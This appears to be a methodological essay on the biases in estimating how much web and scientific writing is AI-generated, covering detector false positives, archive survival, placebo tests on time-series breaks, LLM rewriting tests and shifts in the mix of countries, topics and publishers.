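Old pages that are still online are only part of what people once published, because companies close, owners delete pages and domain names expire. If pages on central sites survive more often, testing the open Pangram model on surviving pages would give a false-positive rate closer to its 7.9% on the most central sites than to its 2.7% on the least central. Researchers would then subtract too many flags and underestimate AI use. This selection would matter less for Binoculars, which flagged 3.8% of old pages on the most central sites and 2.9% on the least central.

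Copies made at the time avoid this problem because later deletions don't affect them. But Common Crawl's archive is incomplete, because it can't collect pages that require a login or sites that block it, which rules out many large social media platforms. During Visokay and colleagues' study period, Common Crawl also changed its crawling policy to combat link spam.

Publishers can also change later samples by blocking crawlers. According to the digital rights group EFF, The New York Times has begun to block the crawler of the Internet Archive, which supplied the pages for Dolezal and colleagues' study. Similar blocks could affect any archive. Russell and colleagues found very little AI text in the Times and two other large newspapers, so losing such sites would make AI text look more common. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pages come from newspapers, and the AI share is 1% among those pages and 25% among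 the other 900. The overall share is 22.6%, but if the newspapers block the crawler, it rises to 25% even though nobody has changed how they write.

Researchers could limit the comparison to sites in both the old and new snapshots. This would remove the effect of blocking but leave out every site created since 2022.

Scientific papers survive better, since journals rarely delete them and usually keep retracted papers online with a notice. But researchers can study the full text only of papers they can obtain. Holzwarth and colleagues could use only open-access papers, and the kinds of authors who publish that way may change from year to year.

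### Old text in the training data

Even genuine, correctly dated old text can give the wrong error rate if developers used it to train the detector or a language model the detector relies on. The open Pangram model is a modified version of Meta's Llama 3.2, and Binoculars uses two models from the Falcon family. Developers train many language models on filtered text from Common Crawl, so these models may have learned from some of the control pages.

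Detectors like Binoculars would probably produce more false flags on old text that was in a language model's training data. Text is more predictable to a language model that was trained on it, and these detectors treat predictable text as a sign of machine writing. Testing whether a text was in a model's training data is called *membership inference*, and *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (2025) points out that it relies on the same signal as these detectors.

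Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, prove that the best possible score is the same for both tasks. It is the ratio

```
Λ(x) = P_M(x) / P_Q(x)
```

where P_M(x) is the probability of text x under the language model and P_Q(x) is its probability in human writing. For detection, this follows from a standard result in statistics, which says that the best way to choose between two sources is to compare how probable each makes the text.

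For membership, they consider an idealised model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly. If x appears k times among N training texts, then P_M(x) is k/N. By chance, x should appear about N × P_Q(x) times. Dividing k by that number gives the same ratio, so a text that appears more often than chance predicts scores high on both tests. Real models are usually trained on their data only once and memorise it less well, so the effect should be weaker for a page that appears once than for text copied across many sites.

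In Koike and colleagues' experiments, methods that were good at detecting AI text also tended to be good at recognising training data, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. Binoculars was the best method they tested for recognising training data, so it may flag some old pages because Falcon was trained on them. Human-written pages from 2026 are newer than that training, so the false-positive rate on them could be lower. If Falcon's training raised the false-positive rate measured on old pages from 1% to 3%, a detector with a sensitivity of 72.5% that flags 12% of new pages would give an estimate of 13% AI pages instead of 15%.

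Classifiers that learn from labelled examples can have the opposite problem. If they were trained on old web pages as examples of human writing, they will probably make fewer mistakes on those pages than on new human ones. The measured false-positive rate is then too low, and researchers count some new human pages as AI text. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) raises the concern that detectors may learn the quirks of a particular collection. For example, if all the human examples are from before 2022 and all the AI examples are newer, a classifier could learn to treat recent topics as a sign of AI. Developers can reduce this risk by generating the AI examples from the old human texts, as Suvanto and colleagues did.

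This possibility also weakens the check on 20,100 pages. If Pangram trained its commercial detector to label old web pages as human, it might do so even when GPT-2 wrote them. Visokay and colleagues note that the two Pangram detectors may share training data, but they don't describe the human examples. They left out benchmark texts that a detector was trained on, but doing the same for the control pages is harder because Meta hasn't published a list of the pages it used to train Llama.

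Existing measurements don't show how large either effect is. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused* (2026), a study of Kazakh text, set several predictability-based detectors to flag 1% of one set of human passages. The detectors then flagged between 0.6% and 1.4% of other human passages. This suggests that a threshold chosen on one set works similarly on another, but the detectors' language models could have been trained on both sets.

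Park and colleagues' manuscripts come closer to a test, because clients sent them privately to an editing company, so the unedited versions are unlikely to be in any training data. Binoculars flagged almost none of them, compared with 3.0% of old English-only web pages. That fits the idea that web pages are falsely flagged because they were in training data, but manuscripts also differ from web pages as a kind of text, and the two teams used different thresholds. The manuscripts from after 2022 can't show which explanation is right, since nobody knows which authors used ChatGPT.

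Researchers could run a cleaner test with the data that Koike and colleagues used for membership inference. It comes from the Pile, a public collection with separate training and test sets, and they ran their methods on models trained only on the training set. Researchers could set a detector to flag 1% of the human texts in the test set, then measure what share it flags in the training set. Because both sets come from the same sources and years, any large difference would probably be due to the model's exposure to the training texts. Koike and colleagues report how well each method separates the two sets overall, which doesn't give the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold. The test would cover only the underlying language model, and researchers would need new human writing to check a classifier trained on old pages.

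## Tests of whether writing would have changed anyway

Even a sound sample of old text can't show how writing would have changed without LLMs. But researchers can check whether trends in writing shifted more sharply when LLMs arrived than they had before, and whether they shifted in the direction LLMs would push them.

### Decades of change before LLMs

Scientists' use of promotional language was rising long before ChatGPT. Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte (2015), in *Use of positive and negative words in scientific PubMed abstracts*, found that positive words such as "novel" and "robust" rose almost ninefold between the late 1970s and 2014, while negative words rose from 1.3% to 3.2%. Neutral and randomly chosen words showed no apparent rise, and neither did positive words in published books, so the change wasn't simply a general trend in English.

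Some words that later became LLM markers were already becoming more common before 2022. *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2022) examined 901,717 abstracts of successful grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health from 1985 to 2020. Of the 139 promotional adjectives whose frequency changed significantly, 130 became more common, including "crucial", "pivotal" and "comprehensive". *Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts* (Halvorson, Wong and Feeley, 2024) applied the same list to 112,916 journal abstracts and found a weaker pattern, with 87 of the adjectives becoming more common and 40 less common. The average number per abstract still rose from 1.1 to 2.6.

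Abstracts were also becoming harder to read. The Flesch Reading Ease score combines sentence length with syllables per word, and a higher score means easier text. Plavén-Sigray, Matheson and colleagues (2017), in *The readability of scientific texts is decreasing over time*, calculated it for 709,577 abstracts published between 1881 and 2015 and found that scores fell by about 0.19 points a year. The share of abstracts scoring below zero, which is harder than the range meant for college graduates, rose from 14% in 1960 to 22% in 2015. The team attributes part of the decline to scientific jargon that isn't specific to any subject, such as "furthermore".

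Neubauer, Bartz-Schmidt and Gelisken (2026), in *A Structural Shift in the Readability of Ophthalmology Abstracts in Late 2023*, found that abstracts in eye research went against this trend, becoming slightly easier to read from 2000 until 2023. Their readability scores then began to fall by 0.222 points a month, or 2.7 points a year, about 14 times the long-run decline that Plavén-Sigray and colleagues measured. Applying the trend from science in general to this field would have wrongly implied that its abstracts were already getting harder to read.

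### Measuring a change of slope

A method called interrupted time series tests whether a trend changed at a given date. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, applied it to 638,937 preprint records dated up to April 2026. Three of their collections come from arXiv and start in 2015, covering artificial intelligence, statistics and quantitative biology. The fourth comes from medRxiv, a preprint server for medicine, and starts in June 2019. For each feature of the abstracts, such as average word length, they calculated a monthly mean and fitted

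```
y_t = β₀ + β₁t + β₂I_t + β₃T_t + ε_t
```

Here y_t is the feature's mean in month t, β₀ is its starting level, and β₁ is its monthly change before the break in November 2022. I_t is 0 before the break and 1 from then on, so β₂ is any sudden jump. T_t counts the months since the break, so β₃ is the change in the monthly slope. ε_t is the part of y_t not accounted for by the other terms.

Suppose a word's frequency was rising by 0.01 uses per 1,000 words each month before the break, β₂ is 0.3 and β₃ is 0.05. Two years after the break, the word is 1.5 uses per 1,000 words above its old trend. The jump (β₂) adds 0.3, and 24 months of faster growth (β₃) add 1.2.

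To compare features, Hubarava and Ineichen convert β₃ to a yearly figure and divide it by the feature's standard deviation before the break. In the example, β₃ is 0.6 a year, so if the standard deviation were 0.3, they would report a slope change of 2.

Word length grew faster than before in all four collections. The slope change for syllables per word was 4.15 in artificial intelligence, 3.78 in quantitative biology, 2.75 in statistics and 1.24 on medRxiv. Reading difficulty, expressed as a US school grade, rose by an extra 0.54 grades a year in artificial intelligence and 0.17 on medRxiv. Most of this came from longer words, which account for 82% of the change in artificial intelligence, or nearly four extra syllables per 100 words each year beyond the old trend.

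Sentence structure changed too. The researchers used software to map which word depends on which, and measured the longest chain of dependent words in each abstract. Nested clauses make these chains longer. The chains had been stable or growing, but after 2022 they became shorter in all four collections. Other features changed less consistently. Words that soften a claim, such as "may", had a more negative slope in the arXiv collections but a more positive one on medRxiv.

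The medRxiv results have the weakest baseline. It covers only the 41 months before November 2022, and 32 of them fall after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the subjects and pace of medical research were unusual.

Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, used a longer baseline and allowed for a shift in level during the worst months of the pandemic. The study covers 1.84 million engineering articles from 2015 to 2025. Between March 2023 and December 2025, 31 marker words appeared in abstracts 82% more often than their earlier trend predicted, and in 2025 alone they appeared about twice as often as predicted. Small errors in the records can create false breaks in such monthly data. When only an article's year is known, the database dates it 1 January, which creates a false peak every January. Cokyasar excluded those articles, about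 8.5% of the total, from the monthly figures.

The same study also tracked four formal words that aren't on published lists of LLM favorites, among them "moreover" and "holistic". They ended up 16% below their trend, so engineers weren't simply becoming more formal. This comparison is imperfect, though, because LLMs may have caused the decline by replacing those words. The numbers of authors, references, pages and articles all stayed within 4% of their trends, which is evidence against a general upheaval in engineering publishing.

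### False dates

A regression like this can show a change of slope at almost any date if the trend was not quite straight. Researchers therefore rerun it with placebo dates, which are earlier dates when nothing relevant happened. Hubarava and Ineichen tested January of each year from 2018 to 2021 on five features in each collection, except that medRxiv's short history allowed only 2021. The table shows some of the slope changes they found.

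| Feature | Jan 2018 | Jan 2019 | Jan 2020 | Jan 2021 | Nov 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "across", artificial intelligence | 2.98 | 3.65 | 4.19 | 4.80 | 6.10 |
| Em dashes, artificial intelligence | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1.18 | 2.35 |
| Longest chain, artificial intelligence | −0.51 | −0.58 | −0.80 | −1.20 | −2.13 |
| Syllables per word, artificial intelligence | 2.80 | 2.77 | 3.25 | 3.75 | 4.15 |
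| Syllables per word, statistics | 2.23 | 2.71 | 2.92 | 3.20 | 2.75 |
| Em dashes, medRxiv | – | – | – | 1.67 | 2.84 |

November 2022 produced the largest change in 19 of the 20 comparisons. The exception was syllables per word in statistics, where three of the four false dates produced changes that were about as large or larger. But the false dates often produced sizable changes in other comparisons too, which the researchers take as evidence that writing was already drifting.

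These figures could also reflect the acceleration after ChatGPT, because the researchers don't say that they removed the later months when testing earlier dates. The figures must reflect some acceleration, since the regression already includes a trend that accounts for steady drift. For example, a series could be flat until November 2022 and then rise steadily until April 2026. With a false break in January 2018, the regression has to fit one straight line through almost five flat years and three and a half rising ones, and it finds a slope change 37% as large as the real one. For false breaks in January 2019, 2020 and 2021, the figures are 46%, 57% and 72%.

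The results for em dashes and for the longest chains are below these percentages at every date, so they show no sign of a change before 2022. The results for syllables per word are well above them. In artificial intelligence, the result for the 2018 date is 67% of the November 2022 figure, which suggests that words were already getting longer at an increasing rate. The comparison is rough because each figure is divided by a standard deviation from a different period.

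Leaving out the months after ChatGPT's release makes the test cleaner. Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, did this in a preregistered analysis of the Discussion sections of 69,632 medRxiv preprints. The share with at least one em dash rose from 4.2% before the release to 11.6% afterward. Among the pre-release preprints alone, the shares before and after the end of June 2021 differed by 0.13 percentage points (95% interval −0.33 to 0.58). Hubarava and Ineichen found a slope change of 1.67 for em dashes in medRxiv abstracts when they used a false date only six months before the real one. The two studies use different parts of the papers, but the contrast suggests that later months may have affected Hubarava and Ineichen's result.

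Czuma also counted em dashes in acknowledgments and data availability statements, which authors have little reason to polish with an LLM, and found hardly any increase. If medRxiv's file conversion had started turning hyphens into em dashes, the count would have risen in every section.

None of this ties the change to November 2022. Hubarava and Ineichen tested no dates between January 2021 and ChatGPT's release, and none after it. Neubauer and colleagues compared many possible dates and found that October 2023, eleven months after the release, best fit the readability scores. Some of the delay probably comes from the time journals take to publish, but the share of medRxiv preprints with em dashes also stayed near 4% through 2023, then reached 8% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Preprints appear soon after authors submit them, so authors must have changed their writing gradually.

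The regression's separate terms are hard to interpret when a change starts gradually. Czuma's model estimates that the em dash share dropped at ChatGPT's release and then rose steeply, but the share never dropped. The model shows a drop because a straight line fitted to a curve that is flat at first and steep later starts below the actual values.

Placebo tests make it unlikely that the change in writing merely continued an earlier trend, but they can't identify the cause. The regression uses only the date, so it would give the same result if better translation software or new editorial habits had changed the prose at the same time. A comparison group of scientists without access to LLMs would help, but Cokyasar points out that no comparable body of writing remained unaffected by these tools.

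### Other years as a comparison

Kobak and colleagues also ran a second kind of placebo test. They repeated their analysis for every year from 2013 to 2023 and counted the words that were far enough above their trend to qualify as excess words. From 2013 to 2019, no word's share of abstracts was more than one percentage point above its predicted value. In 2024, the share containing "potential" was 5.2 points above its predicted value.

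The COVID-19 pandemic shows how much a world event can change scientific vocabulary. Use of words such as "lockdown" and "coronavirus" rose so quickly that the number of excess words reached 190 in 2021, compared with 454 in 2024. Counting forms of the same word, such as "mask" and "masks", only once reduces the figures to 180 and 343.

Nearly all the excess words during the pandemic were topic words, which are mostly nouns. In 2024, most were style words, and two thirds of those were verbs such as "showcasing".

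Kobak and colleagues also compared how much COVID and LLMs changed the words used in abstracts. In 2021, the share of abstracts with at least one of "covid", "pandemic", "coronavirus" and "sars" was 6.9 points above its predicted value. Almost any paper on the disease would contain one of these words, so the figure is close to the real share of COVID papers. This supports the method, since it detected a known event in the right years. The same calculation gives 13.5 points for LLM markers in 2024, about twice the COVID figure.

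The researchers set their thresholds so that most words before the pandemic would fall well below them, which partly explains the low counts for those years. The comparison between 2021 and 2024 is fairer because both years far exceeded the thresholds. It shows that the vocabulary change of 2024 was unusual in size and kind but, like the false dates, doesn't show what caused it.

### How far a trend line can reach

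Even a trend that fitted well until 2022 predicts each later year less reliably. Holzwarth and colleagues calculate the uncertainty of their expected word frequency as

```
Var(p̂_human) = σ̂² X_new (XᵀX)⁻¹ X_newᵀ + σ̂²
```

where X holds the dates used to fit the line and X_new the date to predict. For a straight line through k points, this is the same as

```
σ̂² × ( 1 + 1/k + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² )
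```

σ̂² measures how widely the old points scatter around the line. The 1 in the brackets is there because the new year will have some scatter of its own. The next term, 1/k, comes from uncertainty about the line's height. The last comes from uncertainty about its slope, and it grows with the square of the distance between the predicted date t and the middle of the baseline, t̄. A small error in the slope hardly matters near the middle but moves the line further and further off as it extends.

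The yearly version uses five points, from 2018 to 2022. If they typically scatter by half a percentage point, the standard error grows as follows.

| Predicted year | Value in brackets | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 | 0.7 points |
| 2025 | 3.7 | 1.0 points |
| 2026 | 4.8 | 1.1 points |
| 2030 | 11.2 | 1.7 points |

With monthly data, the line is fitted to 60 points, and the formula makes the prediction look much more reliable. For December 2025, the value in brackets is only 1.26. But the formula treats each month as independent evidence. If a run of papers on one subject keeps a word above the line for half a year, those six months contain less information than six unrelated ones. Hubarava and Ineichen and Cokyasar use standard errors that allow for such runs.

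A larger problem is that the formula assumes the line stays straight. Suppose the share of papers using a word rose by exactly one percentage point a year, from 20% in 2018 to 24% in 2022. The five points lie exactly on a line, so the formula gives a standard error of zero for every future year. The line predicts 27% for 2025. But if use of the word by authors writing without AI had levelled off in 2022, the correct figure would be 24%, and if it had started growing twice as fast, the correct figure would be 30%. The five points can't show how likely such a change is, because they all come from before it.

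Older text can give some idea of the risk of mistaking an ordinary change in writing for LLM use. Holzwarth and colleagues' collection includes about 408,000 papers from before 2017, which they didn't use. They could fit the line to papers from 2012–2016 and use it to estimate LLM use in 2019, when it was practically zero. This would extend the line three years past its baseline, as their own estimate does from 2022 to 2025. Repeating the test for several periods would show how much false LLM use an ordinary bend in the trend can create, and that error could be added to the published one.

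Estimates based on large sets of words are the most sensitive to errors in predicting how writing would have changed without AI. A test on single words, like the one Kobak and colleagues ran for 2013 to 2019, isn't enough to rule out these errors. If each of 300 words drifts a little in the same direction, the share of papers with at least one of them can change much more than the frequency of any single word.

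### Rewriting old text

Rewriting tests add evidence that doesn't depend on dates. Researchers have an LLM revise passages written before ChatGPT and note which words and constructions become more common. If recent writing has changed in the same direction, LLMs are a more likely cause, because there is no particular reason for an unrelated change in fashion starting in 2023 to match an LLM's edits.

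Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, ran this test on research about language processing. They compared 20,259 papers from 2020 to 2022 with 17,501 from July 2023 to the end of 2024, using only conferences and workshops held in both periods. They then took one passage from each of 3,000 papers published in 2022 and had GPT-3.5 revise it. To make the revisions realistic, they used ten prompts based on what colleagues and students said they used, such as "Please polish the following text".

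About 13% of the vocabulary changed significantly in frequency between the two periods. Some of the largest changes were technical, with "embedding" becoming rarer and "prompt" more common as the field moved to newer methods. Others were stylistic, with "use", "good" and "then" becoming rarer and "utilize", "comprehensive" and "subsequently" more common. Miletić and Falk looked for the same words among the strongest changes in the rewritten passages and found almost only general words. The test therefore separated the change in topics from the change in style without anyone sorting the words by hand.

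They also compared 24 broader features of the text. Recent papers and rewritten passages both had longer words and more adverbial clauses, such as those starting with "because" or "while". But the feature that best distinguished the two periods was the frequency of very common words such as "the" and "of", which rose in recent papers but fell in the rewritten passages. Something besides this kind of LLM revision must therefore have changed, perhaps the field's subjects or the way authors used LLMs.

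Miletić and Falk attribute the shift in style to LLMs. The match supports this, but like the word counts, it can't rule out that authors picked up an LLM's habits by reading its output. It also doesn't show how many papers were revised.

Any revision, even by a person, might push a text towards longer or more formal words. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, could check this because they had human revisions to compare with the LLMs' revisions. They used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. The students had revised their drafts after an expert commented on them, and the team gave the same drafts and comments to three LLMs.

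The students typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%. When the LLMs made general revisions, they used 57–90% more adjectives, 40–60% fewer pronouns and 25–50% fewer determiners, such as "the" and "a". When asked for minimal edits, they still used 40–87% more adjectives. Revision alone evidently doesn't produce these changes, at least when students do it.

Preprints have changed in the same way in one respect. Hubarava and Ineichen found that determiners inside prepositional phrases fell from 40.6 to 24.5 per 1,000 words in abstracts of artificial intelligence preprints, while adjectives and compound nouns became more common relative to such phrases. An author makes this change by replacing "the accuracy of the model" with "model accuracy". The essays can't show how large the effect should be in an abstract, because students arguing about cars start from a much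 more personal style than scientists do.

A shift toward LLM-like writing is stronger evidence of AI use when it reverses an earlier trend. LLMs use longer words, but scientists had also been using longer words for decades, so longer words in 2025 are weak evidence by themselves. The evidence from ophthalmology is stronger because abstracts in that field had been getting easier to read for more than twenty years before a rapid increase in word length reversed the trend.

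Writing can also become more similar to LLM text for reasons other than LLM use. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,619 reports that students in one statistics course wrote between 2021 and 2025. The students had the same choice of four datasets every semester, so new subjects can't explain a change in style. The reports became more similar to LLM text, especially in the first and last fifths, where students introduce and discuss their work. But they also became more similar to articles by professional statisticians, which could be the result of better teaching, though the teaching would have to have improved just as LLMs spread. The paper compared the reports with LLM continuations of published articles. Having LLMs revise the students' own reports from 2021 and 2022 would show more directly whether the later reports differ from the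 early ones in the ways that LLM revisions do.

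## Changes in topics, authors and venue rules

The average style of a collection can change when its mix of authors, subjects or journals changes, even if no author writes differently. Researchers call this a composition effect.

In 2022, Holzwarth and colleagues found at least one of 251 marker words in 93% of biomedical papers from the United States but only 75% of those from China. In a collection split evenly between the two countries, 84% of papers would contain at least one. If 40% of the papers were American and 60% Chinese, the expected share would fall to 82.2%.

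A researcher who missed this shift would still expect 84% of papers to contain a marker word without LLMs. That is too high, so the estimate of LLM use would be too low. If 95% of papers now contain a marker word, Holzwarth and colleagues' formula estimates LLM use at 69% with the old mix and 72% with the new one. A shift towards American papers causes the opposite error. If 60% of papers are American, the expected share is 85.8%, and a researcher who ignored the change would estimate LLM use at 69% instead of 65%.

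A trend line already allows for some of this. If China's share of papers grew steadily from 2018 to 2022, the line includes the slow fall in marker words that resulted. The error arises when the mix changes faster or slower than before.

The mix of countries also affects how many papers really involve an LLM. For 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate LLM use at 39% in American papers and 82% in Chinese ones. If a sample went from half American and half Chinese papers to 40% American and 60% Chinese, the overall figure would rise from about 60% to 65%. That increase would be real even if authors in neither country had started using LLMs more.

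### Growth in AI research

Papers on different subjects differ in their style words as well as their technical terms. Suppose "across" appears in 30% of abstracts about AI, where authors often compare results across datasets, and in 10% of other abstracts. If abstracts about AI grow from 20% to 40% of a collection, the share of all abstracts containing "across" rises from 14% to 18%. Removing topic words such as "neural" from the analysis wouldn't prevent this, because "across" fits any subject and wouldn't be removed.

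Kobak and colleagues used ten common words for their lower bound, and found a gap of about 20% in computational fields, compared with 13.5% overall. They calculated each field's gap from its own earlier trend, so growth in computational research relative to the rest of biomedicine can't explain the difference. Growth of deep learning within those fields could still explain part of it.

Topic is also hard to separate from country and publisher. When Kobak and colleagues mapped abstracts by similarity, they found gaps of around 50% in some small areas. One of these areas contained papers on detecting objects with deep learning, mostly by authors in China and mostly in *Sensors*, a journal published by MDPI. Adjusting for topic alone would leave the effects of country and journal mixed together.

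Hubarava and Ineichen tested whether a single fast-growing topic had caused the changes they found in preprints. They sorted the abstracts in each of their four collections into at most ten topics and repeated their regression within each topic. The largest changes were in AI topics that seem to concern deep learning and language models. But writing also changed in similar directions in other AI topics, and in statistics, quantitative biology and medicine.

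This is good evidence that the change wasn't confined to one booming subject. As Hubarava and Ineichen acknowledge, it doesn't show how much of the average change came from shifts between topics. The subjects within each topic could also have changed, since the topics are broad. Their AI collection has 403,247 abstracts, so ten topics would average about 40,000 each. Recalculating the monthly averages with every topic held at its 2022 share would measure the effect of shifts between topics, but not the effect of shifts within them.

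Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving AI papers out. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, studied whether scientists post more preprints once they start using LLMs. They excluded five AI-related arXiv categories from their main analysis because research in those areas was growing so fast. Without those categories, LLM use was associated with a 36% increase in output. Including them raised the figure to about 48%.

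Topics can change even within a single category. Kusumegi and colleagues note that arXiv's category for computation and language once included many linguistics papers but now consists mainly of work on LLMs. A comparison of the category's papers from 2018 and 2025 is therefore partly a comparison of two kinds of research.

### English-speaking and other countries

Holzwarth and colleagues grouped the papers by the country of the first author's institution. For 2025, they estimate LLM use at 37% in mainly English-speaking countries and 72% elsewhere. Authors who write in a second language have more reason to use LLMs, but the method may exaggerate the difference.

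Papers from English-speaking countries already contained more marker words. The published figures imply that, without LLMs, about 93.7% of them would have contained a marker word in 2025, compared with about 82.1% of papers from other countries. Only the remaining papers, about 6% of the English-speaking group and 18% of the others, can reveal LLM use by gaining a marker word. If the expected share for the English-speaking group were one percentage point higher, its estimated LLM use would fall from 37% to about 25%. If the share were one point lower, the estimate would rise to about 46%. The same errors would change the estimate for other countries by less than two points.

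The formula also assumes that every LLM-assisted paper contains a marker word. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers may be better at noticing and removing an LLM's unnatural words. The table shows what would happen if some assisted papers contained no marker words. The figures are approximate because the published shares are rounded.

| Assisted papers with a marker word | Estimate, mainly English-speaking countries | Estimate, other countries |
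|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37% | 72% |
| 98% | 54% | 81% |
| 97% | 70% | 87% |

If 97% of assisted papers from English-speaking countries contained a marker word, and all assisted papers from elsewhere did, the estimates would be 70% and 72%. Nobody has measured these shares, but an error of three points could account for almost all of the gap. Holzwarth and colleagues warn that some of their country estimates may be too low, because they used the same set of words for every country. This set is smaller than the one they used for their main estimates, so an assisted paper is more likely to contain none of the words.

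Other studies find a smaller difference in the same direction. In *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) applied Liang and colleagues' mixture model to more than two million biomedical papers from 2021 to 2024. The estimated share of AI-generated sentences rose from 5.7% to 17.1% in English-speaking countries and from 3.8% to 19.3% elsewhere.

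The starting values are almost certainly false positives, and they differ between the groups. Correcting each group with its own starting value gives about 12% for English-speaking countries and 16% for the rest. This widens the gap from about two points to four, because the English-speaking group had more false positives. Using a single correction for both groups would have left the gap at about two points.

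Liu and colleagues' four-point gap and Holzwarth and colleagues' 35-point gap aren't directly comparable, because one study counts sentences and the other counts papers. But Liu and colleagues' gap is also much smaller in relative terms. Their higher estimate is about a third more than the lower one, while Holzwarth and colleagues' is nearly double. Liang found only slightly higher estimates for biology preprints from China and continental Europe than for those from North America and the United Kingdom.

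Liu and colleagues' results also vary with English proficiency. Between 2021–2022 and 2023–2024, the average share of AI-generated sentences rose by 3.5 percentage points in the Netherlands and 10.2 in China. Across countries, the correlation between adults' English proficiency and the increase was −0.65. Authors in countries with lower proficiency probably use LLMs more, but the evidence doesn't establish that they use them twice as much. All these methods rely on word frequencies, so they would miss some use by authors who remove the words typical of LLMs.

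### Following the same authors

Comparing the same people before and after ChatGPT's release prevents changes in who publishes from affecting the result. It also accounts for each person's long-standing habits, so an author who has always written "crucial" isn't mistaken for a new LLM user.

Kusumegi and colleagues used data from arXiv, the biology server bioRxiv and the social science repository SSRN to follow authors who had posted at least four preprints between 2018 and 2021. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from January to October 2022 and used the originals and rewrites as examples of human and LLM writing. They then estimated the LLM share of each later abstract and counted it as LLM-assisted if the share was above 10%. They counted an author as an LLM user from the month of their first LLM-assisted preprint.

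One study compared LLM users' monthly output before and after their first LLM-assisted preprint with the output of authors who never had one. LLM use was associated with an increase of 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. According to the study, these figures may not measure the causal effect of LLMs, partly because authors chose whether to use them.

Kusumegi and colleagues measured output, but researchers could use the same design to estimate how many authors use LLMs. It wouldn't remove every composition effect, because an author may change subjects or co-authors. The team also counted everyone on an LLM-assisted paper as a user, although on bioRxiv papers with ten authors, an average of only 5.8 contributed substantially to the writing. The result for output held up when they counted only those writers as users, but an estimate of how many authors use LLMs would be more sensitive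 to this error.

A panel of established authors leaves out newcomers. Liu and colleagues found that AI-assisted writing rose more among corresponding authors who had been publishing for less than 15 years, so estimates from an established panel would probably be too low for science as a whole. They also found that, among authors who had published both before and after ChatGPT, the increases were still larger outside English-speaking countries, so new authors don't explain the whole difference between countries.

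One analysis in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) avoids the problem of co-authors by identifying LLM users from their single-authored papers. A researcher counts as a user if LLM-associated terms became more common in the titles and abstracts of those papers after ChatGPT. With few papers per person, the rate can easily rise by chance, so up to half of the researchers could count as users even if nobody used an LLM. Another analysis also requires the researcher's vocabulary to have become more varied, which should reduce such errors but could miss real users.

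Higher output among LLM users also affects prevalence. Suppose half of all authors use LLMs, and each user publishes 36% more papers than a non-user. Users then write 58% of the papers, so their share of papers overstates their share of authors.

LLMs may be changing the mix of countries that papers come from. On bioRxiv, output rose by 89% for LLM users with Asian names at Asian institutions and by 40% for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. If the two groups started with equal output and everyone in them began using LLMs, the first group would end up with about 57% of the papers. A researcher who adjusts for the country mix as if it were unrelated to LLMs would then remove part of the effect of LLMs.

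### Publishers and their rules

Estimates also differ widely between publishers. Kobak and colleagues found gaps of 21% for MDPI and 20% for Frontiers, another open-access publisher, compared with 10% for the Nature family and 7% for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* combined. If publishers like MDPI expand, the overall figure rises even if no publisher's authors use LLMs more. Such publishers may also publish papers sooner, so the text in their articles from a given month would be more recent.

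In *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, Thelwall and Kousha (2026) studied 1.25 million articles from 2021 to 2025, all published by MDPI. For part of the analysis, they used only the 73 journals that had published at least 500 articles in 2021, which excluded journals launched later. The use of LLM-associated terms increased in all fields up to 2024, and changes in the mix of publishers can't explain the rise because all the articles came from one publisher. But the authors and subjects within those journals may have changed, and the results may not apply to other publishers.

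Differences between fields may also have causes other than LLM use. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) estimates that LLMs influenced 15.3% of abstracts in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025. According to the paper, differences between branches of the field may reflect manuscript norms, the share of authors who work in industry or write in a second language, and how long journals take to review papers. Geotechnical journals, for example, could appear to lag in LLM use only because they publish more slowly.

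Repositories also change what they accept. SSRN had a surge of papers from outside the social sciences, probably because of partnerships with journals such as *The Lancet*. Kusumegi and colleagues therefore kept only papers that authors had submitted directly to SSRN. Without that filter, a comparison of 2018 with 2024 would have partly compared social science with medicine.

New rules for authors and reviewers can have similar effects.

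| New rule | What changes in the text | Effect on an estimate of LLM use |
|---|---|---|
| Required limitations section | More general prose in each paper | Too high if the section adds marker words |
| Checklist inside the paper | The same wording in every paper | Too high if the wording includes a marker word |
| New abstract headings | Fixed words in every abstract | Too high if a heading is a marker word |
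| New questions on a peer-review form | More praise, criticism or advice | Too high or too low, depending on the questions |
| Required AI disclosure | A new statement, and perhaps more careful editing | Too high if the statement adds marker words, too low if authors remove them to hide LLM use |

Kobak and colleagues found that the share of abstracts containing "findings" in 2024 was 4.1 percentage points above its expected value. If journals that publish 1% of all abstracts had just introduced the heading "Findings" in their abstracts, that change could account for up to one of those points.

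*Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) found that even before ChatGPT, some sections of student reports resembled LLM text more than others did. A rule that adds or lengthens those sections would make the whole report look more like LLM writing, even if no one used AI.

Holzwarth and colleagues partly avoid this problem by analysing only the Introduction, Methods, Results and Discussion, which excludes any separate limitations section, checklist or disclosure statement. But if authors move their limitations from the Discussion to a separate section, the analysed text gets shorter and may lose marker words, which would lower the estimate.

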